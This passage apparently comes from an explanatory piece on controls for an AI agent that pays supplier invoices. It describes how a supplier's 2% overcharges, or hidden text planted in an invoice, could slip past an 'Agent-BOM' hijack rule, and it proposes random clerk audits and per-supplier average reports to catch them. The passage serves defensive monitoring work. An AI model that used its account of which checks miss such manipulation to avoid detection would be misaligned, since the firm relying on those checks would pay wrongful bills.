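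The toner supplier can do the same to the redesigned invoice workflow. Its £2,448 bill for a £2,400 order is within the 2% tolerance, so the run follows the permitted process. Even if the invoice contained hidden text, the Agent-BOM rule would probably not flag a hijack, because the model's goal would still be to pay a correct invoice.

To catch such cases, the firm has to compare payments with facts from outside the run. A clerk could check 50 randomly chosen invoices a month against orders and delivery records. That is 2.5% of the total, so if the supplier overcharges on 20 orders a year, the clerk has about a 40% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.975^20).

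Comparing many runs would work better here. Accidental misreadings should be sometimes above and sometimes below the order's total, while the toner supplier's invoices are 2% too high every time. A monthly report of the average difference for each supplier would make that pattern obvious after a few orders, even though each payment looks normal by itself. The report wouldn't reveal bills for goods that never arrived.
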